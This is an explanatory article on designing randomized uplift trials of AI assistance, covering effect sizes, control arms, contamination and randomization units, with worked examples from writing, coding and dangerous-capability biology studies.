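# What randomized studies of AI creative and writing assistance teach about uplift trial design

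## What an uplift trial measures

An uplift trial is an experiment in which researchers randomly give some people access to an AI system, set everyone the same task, and compare the results. The people with access are the AI arm, and the rest are the control arm. The design comes from medicine, where researchers use randomized controlled trials to test whether a drug works. Most uplift trials so far have studied writing, creative work, design and coding. A smaller number, known as dangerous-capability trials, use tasks that stand in for steps towards serious harm, such as a biological or cyber attack.

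Uplift is the change in people's performance that access to the AI causes, relative to a stated alternative. Because it measures people's performance, an uplift trial differs from a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions that a model answers on its own. The alternative can be almost anything, including no help, a search engine, or another AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, every participant was randomly assigned either a newer or an older model. The uplift there is the newer model's advantage over the older one, not the benefit of having AI compared with having none.

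"Uplift" suggests a gain, but access to AI can also make people slower or worse, so *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), an interview study of people who run these trials, calls the term a misnomer. Organizations also disagree about its meaning. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) notes that the research institute RAND applies it to any increase in human performance, while the UK's AI Safety Institute uses it to mean help for people who want to do harm. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that the concept is too poorly defined to turn easily into a measurement, so researchers should record many points along a task instead of testing for uplift with a single yes or no. That criticism of the term is fair, but it is much weaker once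 researchers state who the participants are, what they must do, and what they have to work with if they do not get the AI.

### Why chance decides who gets the AI

Comparing people who already write with a chatbot to people who do not can mislead, because early adopters tend to be more skilled and more motivated to begin with, as Kelly and colleagues point out, and might have written better anyway. Testing the same people before and after they receive a chatbot is not much safer. People improve with practice, and a group chosen for its poor first scores will usually score closer to the average the second time, even without help.

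Ideally, a trial would compare each person's work with the AI to the same person's work at the same moment without it. Nobody can observe both, so a randomized trial compares group averages instead. If the groups are large, random assignment gives them about the same mix of strong and weak writers, eager and bored participants, and all other traits, including those nobody thought to measure. The control arm's average therefore estimates what the AI arm would have scored without the AI. If the arms differ by more than chance can explain, and the researchers treated them alike in every other way, the AI caused the difference.

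This reasoning applies only to the groups as randomized. If a third of the AI arm never opens the chatbot and the researcher drops those people from the analysis, the remaining group is self-selected and the original problem returns. Researchers therefore usually start with the effect of assignment, which is the difference in outcomes between the arms as randomized, whether or not people used the AI. This effect is an average, so an effect of zero can mean that the AI did nothing or that it helped novices and hindered experts by the same amount.

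### A worked example

In a hypothetical trial, 200 people each write a short product description, 100 with a chatbot and 100 without. Raters score each text from 0 to 10 without knowing which arm it came from. The AI arm averages 6.4 and the control arm 5.6, a difference of 0.8 points.

Whether a 0.8-point effect is large depends on how much scores vary. The standard deviation (SD) is roughly how far a typical score lies from the average. If the SD is 2.0 points in both arms, the effect is 0.8 ÷ 2.0 = 0.4 SD. If scores also follow a bell curve, the average person in the AI arm outscores about 66% of the control arm.

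Another draw of the coin would have given a somewhat different answer. The standard error estimates how much the difference between arms would vary from one such trial to the next:

2.0 × √(1/100 + 1/100) ≈ 0.28 points

A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the result. Here it runs from 0.25 to 1.35 points, or from 0.12 to 0.68 SD. If researchers repeated the trial many times and calculated an interval the same way each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true effect. The interval reflects only chance variation, and does not account for bias from a poor scoring guide or from cheating in the control arm.

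Now suppose that the client accepts only excellent texts, and that 30 people in the AI arm reach that standard against 20 in the control arm. The risk ratio is the success rate in the AI arm divided by the success rate in the control arm, so it is 30% ÷ 20% = 1.5. A ratio of 1 would mean no effect. The interval around 1.5 depends heavily on the number of participants:

| People in each arm | Successes, AI arm | Successes, control arm | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
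|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 | 4 | 1.5 | 0.50 to 4.5 |
| 100 | 30 | 20 | 1.5 | 0.92 to 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 300 | 200 | 1.5 | 1.28 to 1.75 |

With 100 people in each arm, the average score shows a gain, but the success rate for the same texts is consistent with no effect. The success rate is less precise because sorting texts into accepted and rejected discards the difference between a near miss and a hopeless attempt.

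An effect in SDs depends on how much the participants' scores vary. Among writers of very similar ability, with an SD of 1.0, the same 0.8 points would be 0.8 SD. A risk ratio doesn't show the starting rate, since rises from 1% to 2% and from 40% to 80% both give a ratio of 2.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader ratio as the main measure for danger: performance with the AI divided by performance without it, whatever the scale. The paper argues that this makes results comparable across tasks, even for subjective quality scores. That claim seems too strong, because the ratio depends on where the scale starts. In the invented trial, the ratio of average scores is 6.4 ÷ 5.6 = 1.14. If the raters had used a scale from 10 to 20, it would be 16.4 ÷ 15.6 = 1.05 for the same texts, while the effect in SDs would stay at 0.4. Ratios make most sense for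 quantities with a true zero, such as successes or minutes. Even then, the ratio has no finite value when nobody in the control arm succeeds. The paper treats that case as a warning flag for a new capability. This is a reasonable prompt to look harder, but a small control arm can easily record no successes when the true rate is only low.

### Three questions of validity

A narrow interval around the wrong quantity is worth very little. Researchers commonly ask three further things of a trial.

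A trial has construct validity if its task measures what the researchers intend it to measure. Kelly and colleagues give the example of a study that claims to measure writing quality but counts only words or grammatical errors. An AI that makes text longer and smoother would raise such a score whether or not anyone wrote better. In a dangerous-capability trial, the gap between the task and the ability being studied can be much wider, because the task has to be a safe substitute. For instance, a written plan for laboratory work may be poor evidence of whether its writer could carry it out.

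A trial has internal validity if its comparison is fair. Random assignment ensures this only at the start. The comparison becomes unfair if the AI arm also receives extra training, if people in the control arm secretly use a chatbot, or if the weakest members of one arm drop out.

The last question, external validity, is whether the result holds for other people, tasks, settings and models. Students may not respond to AI as professionals do, and a finding about one model may not apply to its successor. Dangerous-capability trials have an added difficulty, because researchers cannot recruit actual attackers and must study stand-ins.

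Kelly and colleagues observe that a well-identified effect on an invalid measure is not evidence of AI's impact, and that an effect must be credible before it can be generalized.

### From product descriptions to pathogens

Researchers studied writing and coding first largely for practical reasons. A person can write a product description in twenty minutes, online panels supply willing participants cheaply, and any commercial chatbot can serve as the treatment. Automated tests can also check much of the code. Nobody is at risk if a participant does unusually well. Vaccaro and colleagues remark that researchers in human-computer interaction have run controlled experiments for decades, but almost exclusively for benign purposes such as writing assistance and medical decisions.

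Interest in the dangerous cases comes partly from AI developers' promises. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) report in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting safety tests, that many leading companies have committed to test their systems regularly for dangerous capabilities, including help with chemical and biological misuse. The wording of these commitments points towards trials. Vaccaro and colleagues quote commitments by OpenAI to track whether its models give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating biological threats, by Anthropic to identify whether its models "significantly help" people deploy weapons of mass destruction, and by Google to track assistance with "high impact cyber attacks". Counterfactual assistance is help beyond what a person could have managed anyway, which cannot be measured by testing the model alone.

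According to Paskov and colleagues, the European Union's AI Act requires evaluations of the most advanced models, and laws in New York and California require public reporting of safety evaluations. These laws leave the choice of method fairly open, but the EU also has an accompanying code of practice that names specific methods. The encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists human uplift studies, benchmarks and red teaming (deliberate attempts to draw harmful output from a model) among the evaluations that signatories agree to conduct.

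In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used its Claude chatbot for worrying biological research (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*). These cases show that people seek this kind of help, but because there is no control arm, they cannot show how far the same scientists would have got without Claude. Many researchers and policymakers focus instead on how much AI can help non-experts, whose lack of laboratory experience has often reassured people, according to Jia, Bostock and Mak in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*.

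### When an underestimate is dangerous

Many common flaws in trials shrink the measured effect. People in the control arm who secretly use AI narrow the gap between the arms, and so do people in the AI arm who barely use it. In a productivity study this does limited damage, because the researchers can explain that the true benefit is probably larger, and readers will call the estimate cautious. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) describe a flaw of this type in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Software developers stayed out of a METR study because they did not want to work without AI. The researchers concluded that these absences probably lowered their estimate of AI's speed-up, called the data unreliable and began redesigning the experiment, a delay that put nobody in danger.

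The same flaw in a trial of biological misuse could help clear a dangerous model for release. Vaccaro and colleagues say that missing a model that pushes a malicious actor past a catastrophic threshold is worse than a false alarm. They therefore recommend recruiting enough people to give the trial at least 95% power, meaning at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would worry researchers.

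Kelly and colleagues worry more about the opposite mistake, arguing that false positives set bad precedents in a young field. They recommend that researchers claim a new effect of AI only when the p-value (the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the AI had no effect) is below 0.005, instead of the usual 0.05. A stricter threshold also misses more real effects. If the true effect in the invented writing trial were 0.4 SD, a trial with 100 people in each arm would detect it about 81% of the time at the usual threshold and only about 51% of the time at the stricter one. Kelly and colleagues tell researchers to plan larger samples to compensate, which is sound advice when participants are cheap to recruit. When each participant needs weeks of supervised laboratory time, larger samples may be impossible, and a trial about danger should then accept more false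 positives.

The asymmetry also changes how to read a confidence interval. With 100 people in each arm, the interval for the risk ratio ran from 0.92 to 2.5. A company deciding whether to buy the chatbot will look at the lower end and conclude that it may be paying for nothing. Someone responsible for safety has to look at the upper end, where the AI more than doubles the success rate. "No significant difference" describes this result accurately, but it is no reassurance about safety when the interval includes such a large effect. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans recall in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that when a 2025 wet-lab trial found no significant difference in overall success, some readers saw confirmation that hands-on skill matters, and others thought the models of the time were too weak.

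To support a claim of safety, researchers need to name in advance the smallest effect that would concern them and show that the whole interval lies below it. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend this approach, known as equivalence testing, and mention a fivefold ratio as one possible threshold. But the threshold has to suit the task. In the invented trial, 20% of the control arm succeeded, so a fivefold increase would require everyone in the AI arm to succeed.

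Overstating uplift can also do harm, because a false alarm can keep a useful system from researchers who work on vaccines and cyber defence. McCaslin and colleagues warn that a poorly motivated or poorly equipped human comparison group produces an artificially low baseline, which can make a model look more dangerous than it is. People who know they were not given the AI may also stop trying, which widens the gap between the arms for reasons unrelated to the model's abilities.

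## Choosing what to compare the AI against

Uplift depends on what the AI is compared against, so researchers need to decide what the control arm may use and then check that its members use nothing else. One early writing experiment designed its comparison unusually carefully, and some people in the control arm still used AI.

### The 2023 writing experiment

In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang recruited 453 college-educated professionals online in January and February 2023. The participants worked in marketing, grant writing, consulting, data analysis, human resources and management. Each completed two 20- to 30-minute writing tasks from their own line of work, such as a press release, a short report or a delicate email, and earned a bonus for quality. Experienced people from the same occupations graded the texts from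 1 to 7 without knowing which arm each text came from.

Between the two tasks, half of the participants had to register for ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, a model now several generations old. They received some guidance and could use ChatGPT on the second task if they found it useful. The other half had to register for Overleaf, an online editor for the typesetting language LaTeX. Overleaf is little help in writing a press release.

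Registering for new software takes time and patience. If only the AI arm had done it, the chore might have caused part of the difference between the arms, for instance because irritated people write worse. A sham sign-up for Overleaf gave the control arm roughly the same chore. The software also had to be useless for the task, and fewer than 5% of the control arm reported using it.

The two arms were not perfectly matched, because 11% of the AI arm dropped out before the end, compared with 6% of the control arm. This may be because ChatGPT was harder to sign up for. In the working-paper version, Noy and Zhang (2023) mention technical difficulties that kept about 8% of the AI arm from registering. Unequal dropout can bias the comparison. Everyone had written one text before the AI arm was offered ChatGPT, so Noy and Zhang could reduce this risk by comparing each person's change in grade instead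 of the second grade alone. They also recalculated the effect after trimming the best or the worst results from the arm that had kept more people (a method known as Lee bounds), and the finding held.

On the second task, the control arm took 27 minutes on average. The AI arm took 11 minutes less and scored 0.45 SD higher on quality. The correlation between a person's first and second grades was 0.41 in the control arm but 0.14 in the AI arm, mainly because people whose first text was weak gained the most from ChatGPT.

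Time and quality are hard to interpret separately. People with a chatbot can finish early or use the spare time to improve the text, so when they finish much faster, their grades may understate how much the chatbot could improve quality. Noy and Zhang therefore required a fifth of the participants to spend exactly 15 minutes on each task. In this fixed-time group, ChatGPT raised grades by 0.33 SD. But the group was small, the confidence interval included zero, and the two arms had already differed in their first-task grades, so the result is compatible with the main finding but adds little to it.

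The graders also scored texts that ChatGPT wrote without human help. Participants who used ChatGPT scored no higher than ChatGPT alone. A third of the AI arm reported submitting the first output unedited, and most of those who did edit made only superficial changes. To a large extent, then, the experiment compared ChatGPT's writing with people's writing. A comparison with the control arm alone could not have shown this, because the gain of 0.45 SD could have come from people collaborating with the chatbot or from people copying its output.

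### From the effect of assignment to the effect of use

About 80% of the AI arm used ChatGPT on the second task. Noy and Zhang estimate that 10% to 20% of the control arm used it too, based on participants' reports and snapshots of their text taken every minute. Use of AI by people assigned to the control arm is called contamination. The 0.45 SD effect of assignment is therefore the difference between a group in which most people used ChatGPT and a group in which some did.

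A short calculation turns this into an effect of use, which is the effect on people whose assignment decided whether they used the AI. If 15% of the control arm used ChatGPT, the middle of the estimated range, the participants divide as follows:

- 15% would use ChatGPT in either arm.
- 20% would not use it in either arm.
- 65% would use it only in the AI arm.

Assignment can change the grades of the last group only, because the others behave the same way wherever chance puts them. The average effect across everyone is therefore 65% of the effect on that group:

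0.45 = 0.65 × effect of use

effect of use = 0.45 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 0.69 SD

The estimate is 0.64 SD with 10% contamination and 0.75 SD with 20%. Chance variation creates more uncertainty. The working paper's 95% confidence interval for the effect of assignment is 0.27 to 0.63 SD. Even if the 65-point gap is exactly right, dividing that interval by 0.65 gives about 0.42 to 0.97 SD.

Noy and Zhang make the same kind of correction with two-stage least squares, a regression method that first estimates how much assignment changed people's use of ChatGPT, and then how much that change in use affected their results. The corrected estimates are higher, and Noy and Zhang describe the uncorrected ones as lower bounds on the effect of using ChatGPT.

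The division relies on several assumptions. Assignment to the AI arm must affect grades only by changing whether people use the AI. The sham sign-up makes this more plausible, but the assumption would fail if the guidance on ChatGPT also made people try harder. The division also assumes that nobody would use the AI in the control arm but not in the AI arm, that one participant's use doesn't affect another's work, and that the researchers measured use correctly. If 30% of the control arm had secretly used ChatGPT, the gap in use would have been 50 points and the effect of use 0.9 SD. The estimate applies only to the 65% whose use depended on their assignment. The trial cannot show how much ChatGPT helped people who used it without encouragement in early 2023, who were probably more enthusiastic than average.

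Dividing a risk ratio by the gap in use gives the wrong answer. In the invented product-description trial, 30% of the AI arm and 20% of the control arm wrote an excellent text, a ratio of 1.5. Dividing the 10-point difference by the 65-point gap in use gives an effect of about 15 points for the people whose use depended on assignment. If 20% of them would have succeeded without AI, about 35% would succeed with it, a ratio of about 1.8. Dividing 1.5 by 0.65 would have given 2.3.

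An employer who plans to offer staff a chatbot can expect some of them to ignore it, so the effect of assignment is a reasonable forecast of what the offer will do. Someone set on causing harm would probably use a chatbot that helped, so the effect of use is a closer estimate of how much AI would help them. Dangerous-capability trials should report both effects, along with the share of each arm that used AI.

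### What the control arm may use

Practitioners have not settled on a standard control. Paskov and colleagues found that some of the trials discussed in their interviews limited the control arm to basic web search, while others gave it human experts or different software, so the trials measured uplift over different alternatives.

| Control arm may use | Question the trial answers | Main drawback |
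|---|---|---|
| No outside tools | How much does the AI help someone who would otherwise work unaided? | Few people work this way, so the uplift may look larger than it would in practice |
| Internet only, without AI | What does the AI add to search engines, videos and reference sites? | It describes a world without AI |
| An older AI model | How much better is the new model than its predecessor? | Small steps between models can add up to a large change |
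| Open-weight models | What does the AI add to models that anyone can already download? | Researchers must find the best of these models and help people use them well |
| A human expert's help | Can the AI replace a knowledgeable adviser? | Experts are costly and differ from one another |

A control group without AI still uses other technology. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues pointed out that programmers had autocomplete before they had AI coding assistants. The interviewees suggest describing the tools or working methods that the AI would displace, which is more informative than the label "control".

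The materials that both arms receive can also affect the measured uplift. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) compared novices who had several AI models with novices who had only the internet, on computer-based biology questions. For one of the longer tasks, they gave the novices the published paper on which the task was based, so neither a search engine nor a chatbot could help by finding it. The researchers note that this made the task closer to interpreting a paper than to finding one, and that it probably narrowed the possible uplift.

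Across all the tasks, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as internet-only novices (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Zhang and colleagues also had scores from human experts on four of the question sets, and the novices with AI beat the experts on three of them. The experts were a reference group, not a randomly assigned control arm, and they had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. Their scores help readers judge how high the novices' scores were. Measuring what novices would have achieved with an expert to consult would require a different trial, one that randomly gives some novices an expert and others an AI.

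### The right control for a release decision

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know what the release would change. Without it, people would still have the internet, older chatbots and open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The control group that best matches this decision therefore has access to the internet and the best AI already freely available. If a downloadable model helps a novice almost as much as the new one does, withholding the new one offers little protection.

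When this control is used alone, however, gradual changes in the reference point can hide a large change in absolute capability. Suppose that 4% of novices can complete some dangerous task with the internet alone, and that each new generation of models raises the success rate by 30%. The risk ratio in every trial would be only 1.3, but after five generations the success rate would be almost 15%, nearly four times where it started. One of the researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called this a "boiling frog" problem. Developers could also justify their own releases by pointing to models that others had already released.

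An internet-only control avoids this because it changes less over time. It also errs on the side of caution, since a new model's advantage over the internet will be larger than its advantage over freely available models, as long as those models help people at least a little. An internet-only trial that convincingly rules out a worrying effect is therefore good evidence that the release would add little danger on the tasks tested. If the trial finds a large effect, it doesn't show how much of that effect people could already get elsewhere.

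The best design has three arms: one with the internet only, one that adds freely available AI, and one that adds the new model. Comparing the new model with the internet alone measures how much danger AI creates in total, while comparing it with freely available AI measures what this release would contribute. A third arm is expensive when each participant needs weeks in a laboratory. If researchers can afford only two, the internet-only control is usually the better choice for trials about danger, because it errs on the side of caution and its results are easier to compare from year to year.

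### Why the control arm changes over time

When participants in the control arm may work however they like, the comparison changes as AI use spreads. In Noy and Zhang's experiment, 32% of participants had used ChatGPT before the study. Two weeks after the experiment, 18% of the former control arm reported using ChatGPT at work in the past week, and by two months the figure was 27%. Late in 2025, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 1,174 adults in Argentina, reported in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, in which 68% of the less educated group and 77% of the more educated group had used AI before. The two populations differ, so these figures do not show a trend, but few researchers could now recruit a control arm that is new to chatbots.

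As AI spreads, more people in the control arm may use it, which can shrink the measured effect of assigning people to AI even if the tool is just as useful. Suppose that researchers repeated the 2023 trial with the same chatbot, the same 80% use in the AI arm and the same 0.69 SD effect of use, but that half of the control arm now used AI. The gap in use between the arms would fall from 65 points to 30, and the effect of assignment would fall from 0.45 SD to about 0.21 SD. A reader who saw only the two assignment effects might wrongly conclude that the chatbot had become worse. Detecting the smaller effect with the same statistical power would also take almost five times as many participants.

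Many search engines now put an AI-written answer above the links, so a control arm with "ordinary web search" has some AI unless researchers remove it. Zhang and colleagues told control participants to search in Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out the AI overview. In the 2025 wet-lab trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) blocked both AI overviews and chatbots.

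These steps keep an internet-only control roughly comparable from year to year, but it resembles real work less and less. The participants also change. Someone who has relied on a chatbot for two years may be out of practice at finding and judging sources, and could do worse without AI than a similar person would have in 2022. That would raise the measured uplift even if the AI had not improved. Researchers can at least report when the trial took place, what the control arm could use, and how often its members normally use AI.

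### Keeping AI out of the control arm

Paskov and colleagues quote a researcher who expects cheating to be much more common in these studies than in drug trials, where a patient in the control arm probably could not obtain the drug. People in the control arm of an AI study can easily open a chatbot in their browser. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) estimated that 33% to 46% of workers on the online marketplace Mechanical Turk used a language model for a paid summarizing task. The control arm can also be exposed to AI indirectly, when friends in the AI arm pass on what they have learned.

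*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) describes an experiment that randomly gave crowd workers different instructions and obstacles on a summarizing task. With no countermeasures, an estimated 27.6% used a language model. Asking workers to summarize the text "in your own words" made no clear difference. Showing the text as an image, so that workers could not copy it into a chatbot, lowered the estimate to 21.5%. This obstacle would be much weaker today because current chatbots can read images.

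To limit and detect AI use in the control arm, Cruces and colleagues told everyone not to consult outside sources, warned anyone who left the experiment's web page, and saved each answer every minute. In the control arm 31% left the page, but so did 19% of the AI arm, who had a chatbot built into it, so leaving did not prove cheating. The researchers then searched the saved answers of the control participants who had left for direct signs of AI, such as fragments of a chatbot conversation, and for sudden jumps in length. They found direct signs in 6% of the control arm and suspicious jumps in another 7%. Their estimate of 13% contamination, against 84% use in the AI arm, is more careful than most, but it would miss anyone who read a chatbot's answer on a phone and typed it out.

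Monitoring also changed what the experiment measured. The rules excluded all outside sources, so the control arm had no web search and the trial compared AI with unaided work. That comparison suits a task that supplies all the information participants need, but it would be a poor fit for a trial of biological misuse, where finding information is a large part of what a novice has to do.

Researchers can monitor participants even more closely. *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026) reports a trial with university students that required screen recordings to check for unauthorized resources. A recording captures most activity on the computer but not on a second device. Participants who know their recordings may be reviewed may also search more cautiously than they would at home.

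Supplying locked-down computers is more reliable, but only while participants are using them. Strict blocking also tends to remove more than AI. Hong and colleagues blocked email and messaging, and let participants read online forums but not post. This kept help from other people out of the comparison between AI and the internet, but it also prevented participants from asking someone for help, which a real novice would probably do early on.

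The same trial put the two arms in separate spaces, which makes it harder for them to share tips. However, any difference in equipment or staff between the rooms would look like an effect of the AI. Separate rooms are also impossible in most workplaces, where colleagues with and without access sit side by side. Staggered schedules are an easier substitute, provided that the arms do not work at systematically different times of day.

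After the task, researchers can run an amnesty survey, in which participants can admit to breaking the rules without penalty. This takes little effort and doesn't make the task less realistic, but it depends on honesty. In the crowd-work experiment, strict automatic checks identified 31 workers as users of a language model, and only 11 of them admitted it. In Hong and colleagues' exit survey, 4 of the 76 control participants reported occasional use of AI for the study. If the control participants were as reluctant to admit it as the crowd workers, the true number would be about 11, although people in a supervised laboratory had far fewer chances to cheat.

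Some practitioners remove rule-breakers from the data. This is reasonable as a check on the main result, and Hong and colleagues reached the same conclusions with and without their four rule-breakers. Removing them in the main analysis is as risky as dropping people who never open the chatbot, because those who cheat may be the people who were struggling most or who know AI best. It is better to keep everyone, report the effect of assignment, and use the estimated contamination to calculate the effect of use.

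A bonus for good work encourages serious effort, but it also gives the control arm a reason to open a chatbot. Zhang and colleagues could not rule out AI use outside their platform, but argued that participants had little reason to cheat because most of those doing the written tasks were in-person staff paid by the hour, with no reward for performance. That arrangement also gives people less reason to persevere with a hard problem, whereas an attacker would presumably be highly motivated. A strict ban on AI also makes recruitment harder, because some people, like the developers in METR's productivity study, will not sign up for work they may have to do without AI.

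## Recruiting participants and deciding what to randomize

Some people won't join a trial that might assign them to work without AI, so participants can differ from the people a researcher wants to learn about. Researchers must also choose the unit of randomization, which can be a person, a team or a single task. Coding trials have used all three. One found that AI cut the time for a task by more than half, and another found that it slowed people down by 19%. The slowdown came with newer models than the speed-up, so better AI cannot explain the difference.

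### One fixed task

In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues tested GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. In May and June 2022 they advertised a job on the freelancing site Upwork, sent out 166 offers, and randomly assigned the 95 programmers who accepted to work with or without Copilot. Everyone had to write a simple web server in JavaScript, and was timed from opening the assignment until the code passed all 12 automated tests. Both groups could search the web, and pay ranged from $20 for taking more than two and a half hours to $160 for finishing within 30 minutes.

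The AI arm took 71 minutes on average and the control arm 161, a reduction of 55.8% (95% confidence interval 21% to 89%).

Completion times are easy to compare when everyone does the same task and finishes when their code passes the same tests. But the result then depends on one task, which may suit AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, object that a basic web server is unlike most professional work and probably resembles a lot of the code that AI models were trained on. The recruits were also unusual, as most came from India and Pakistan and their median income was below $20,000 a year. Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which makes Copilot.

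The average times also leave out everyone who failed to finish. Of the 45 people with Copilot and the 50 without, 35 in each arm completed the task and the survey, so the comparison is no longer between the groups as randomized. If Copilot helped some weak programmers finish slowly, their times count in the AI arm while similar people in the control arm are left out, and the true gain would be larger than 55.8%. It would be smaller if Copilot's slowest users gave up. Reporting the share of each arm that finishes by a given deadline avoids this problem.

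A trial with a harder fixed task found a smaller effect. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 full-time Google engineers a complex task typical of a large company. They estimate that three AI features cut the time by about 21%, with a wide confidence interval. The participants, task and tools all differed from those in the Copilot trial, so we can't tell which of these differences made the effect smaller.

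### Access inside companies

Employers can run a trial without advertising for volunteers. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) analysed experiments from 2022 and 2023 in which Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company gave Copilot to randomly chosen developers. The companies wanted to decide whether to adopt the tool. Nearly 5,000 developers took part while doing their normal jobs. The main measure was the number of pull requests each developer completed per week. A pull request is a bundle of code changes submitted for colleagues to review.

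Combining the three experiments, Cui and colleagues estimate that using Copilot raised weekly pull requests by 26%, with a standard error of 10.3 points. The 95% confidence interval, roughly 6% to 46%, is wide for so many people, partly because developers' output varies a lot from week to week and in many weeks they complete no pull requests. The arms also differed in their use of Copilot only briefly. At Microsoft, 8.5% of the AI arm signed up in the first two weeks. Reminder emails in February 2023 raised that to 42.5%, but in April the company ended the experiment early because people in the control arm were asking for access.

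The separate estimates were 27% at Microsoft, 18% at Accenture and 54% at the third company, and only Microsoft's was statistically distinguishable from zero. A second experiment at Accenture was abandoned after layoffs affected 42% of the participants. Including it, with assumptions about who had used Copilot, lowers the combined estimate to 21%. Field trials are less artificial than set tasks, but researchers have little control over how long the comparison lasts.

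Microsoft randomized 616 of its developers individually and another 1,130 by team. Randomizing individuals gives the most precise result for a given number of people, provided that one person's tool doesn't affect a colleague's output, but in software it often does. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 718 firms as they adopted AI, without randomization. They found that AI agents, which carry out multi-step work on their own, lengthened code review and led to more requests for revisions. In a trial that randomizes individuals, some of this extra reviewing would fall on colleagues in the control arm and slow them down, so the trial would overstate the benefit of AI. Tips passed from one arm to the other would make it understate the benefit. Randomizing whole teams keeps most of this influence within one arm.

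The cost is precision. Members of a team resemble one another, so six people from one team provide less information than six people from different teams. The usual correction multiplies the required sample by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the team size and ρ is the share of the variation in output that lies between teams. Microsoft's teams had 6.2 members on average. If ρ were 0.1, the factor would be 1 + 5.2 × 0.1 = 1.52, and the 1,130 developers randomized by team would be worth only about 740 randomized individually.

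### Each developer's own tasks

Pull requests are an imperfect measure, because developers with AI might split the same work into more of them. In METR's early-2025 trial, Becker and colleagues avoided this problem by defining the tasks before randomizing them. They recruited 16 experienced developers who had worked on their large open-source projects for five years on average, and paid them $150 an hour. The developers listed bug fixes, features and other real work they planned to do, and split anything that would take more than about two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task.

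On tasks randomly assigned to allow AI, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the leading models at the time. Developers recorded their screens and reported how long each task took, including changes after review.

The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

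The raw averages differed by even more, 34%, but chance had given the AI condition slightly harder tasks. The researchers corrected for this with the regression

log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F

where T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the coin allowed AI and 0 if not, and F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI. The term with F removes differences in difficulty. It adds no bias, because developers made the forecasts before the coin flip. The proportional change in time is e^β − 1, so a slowdown of 19% corresponds to a β of about 0.17.

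Randomizing tasks means that each developer's work with AI is compared mainly with the same developer's work without it. This removes most of the effect of skill differences between developers, so 16 people could produce a usable estimate. But because all 246 tasks came from those 16 people, the researchers would have learned more about these developers from additional tasks, but little about anyone else. When they resampled developers as well as tasks, they got a somewhat wider interval. The developers also chose the order of their tasks after random assignment, so they could have saved the work without AI for their most energetic hours. None reported doing this, but the researchers couldn't rule it out.

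Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five. Developers were too optimistic about AI and may have overused it. They knew their projects very well, so they needed less help. The projects were large and complex, and the AI lacked the unwritten knowledge that their maintainers relied on. Its output was also unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. Most of these reasons are specific to experts working on mature projects, and the researchers warn against applying the result to other settings.

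Judged by lines of code, the AI tools that slowed these developers down would have looked like a large improvement. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that ten of the developers added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines of code per task when they could use AI (95% confidence interval).

| Trial | What the coin flip assigned | Participants | Measure | Estimated effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
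| Peng and colleagues | People | 95 freelancers | Time to finish one set task | 56% less time |
| Cui and colleagues | People or teams | Nearly 5,000 employees | Pull requests per week | 26% more, among users |
| Becker and colleagues | Tasks | 16 experts on their own projects | Time to finish tasks listed in advance | 19% more time |

### What developers believed

Developers in METR's trial forecast before starting work that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20%. That belief differs from the measured slowdown by 39 percentage points. Outside experts did no better, with those in economics predicting a 39% reduction and those in machine learning 38%. Some developers said that working with AI took less effort, which may be part of why it felt faster. After the trial, 69% kept using Cursor.

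People sometimes overestimate how much AI helps and sometimes underestimate it, so no fixed correction can turn what they say into an estimate of uplift. In the Copilot trial, for example, both arms guessed that the tool raised productivity by about 35%, well below the measured effect.

Surveys have the same weakness and add a selection problem. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 how much AI had changed their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, while median estimates of the change in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. METR's staff, who know about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, reported the smallest gains in value. Only about 2% of the people contacted by email responded, and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI.

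### The follow-up and the missing tasks

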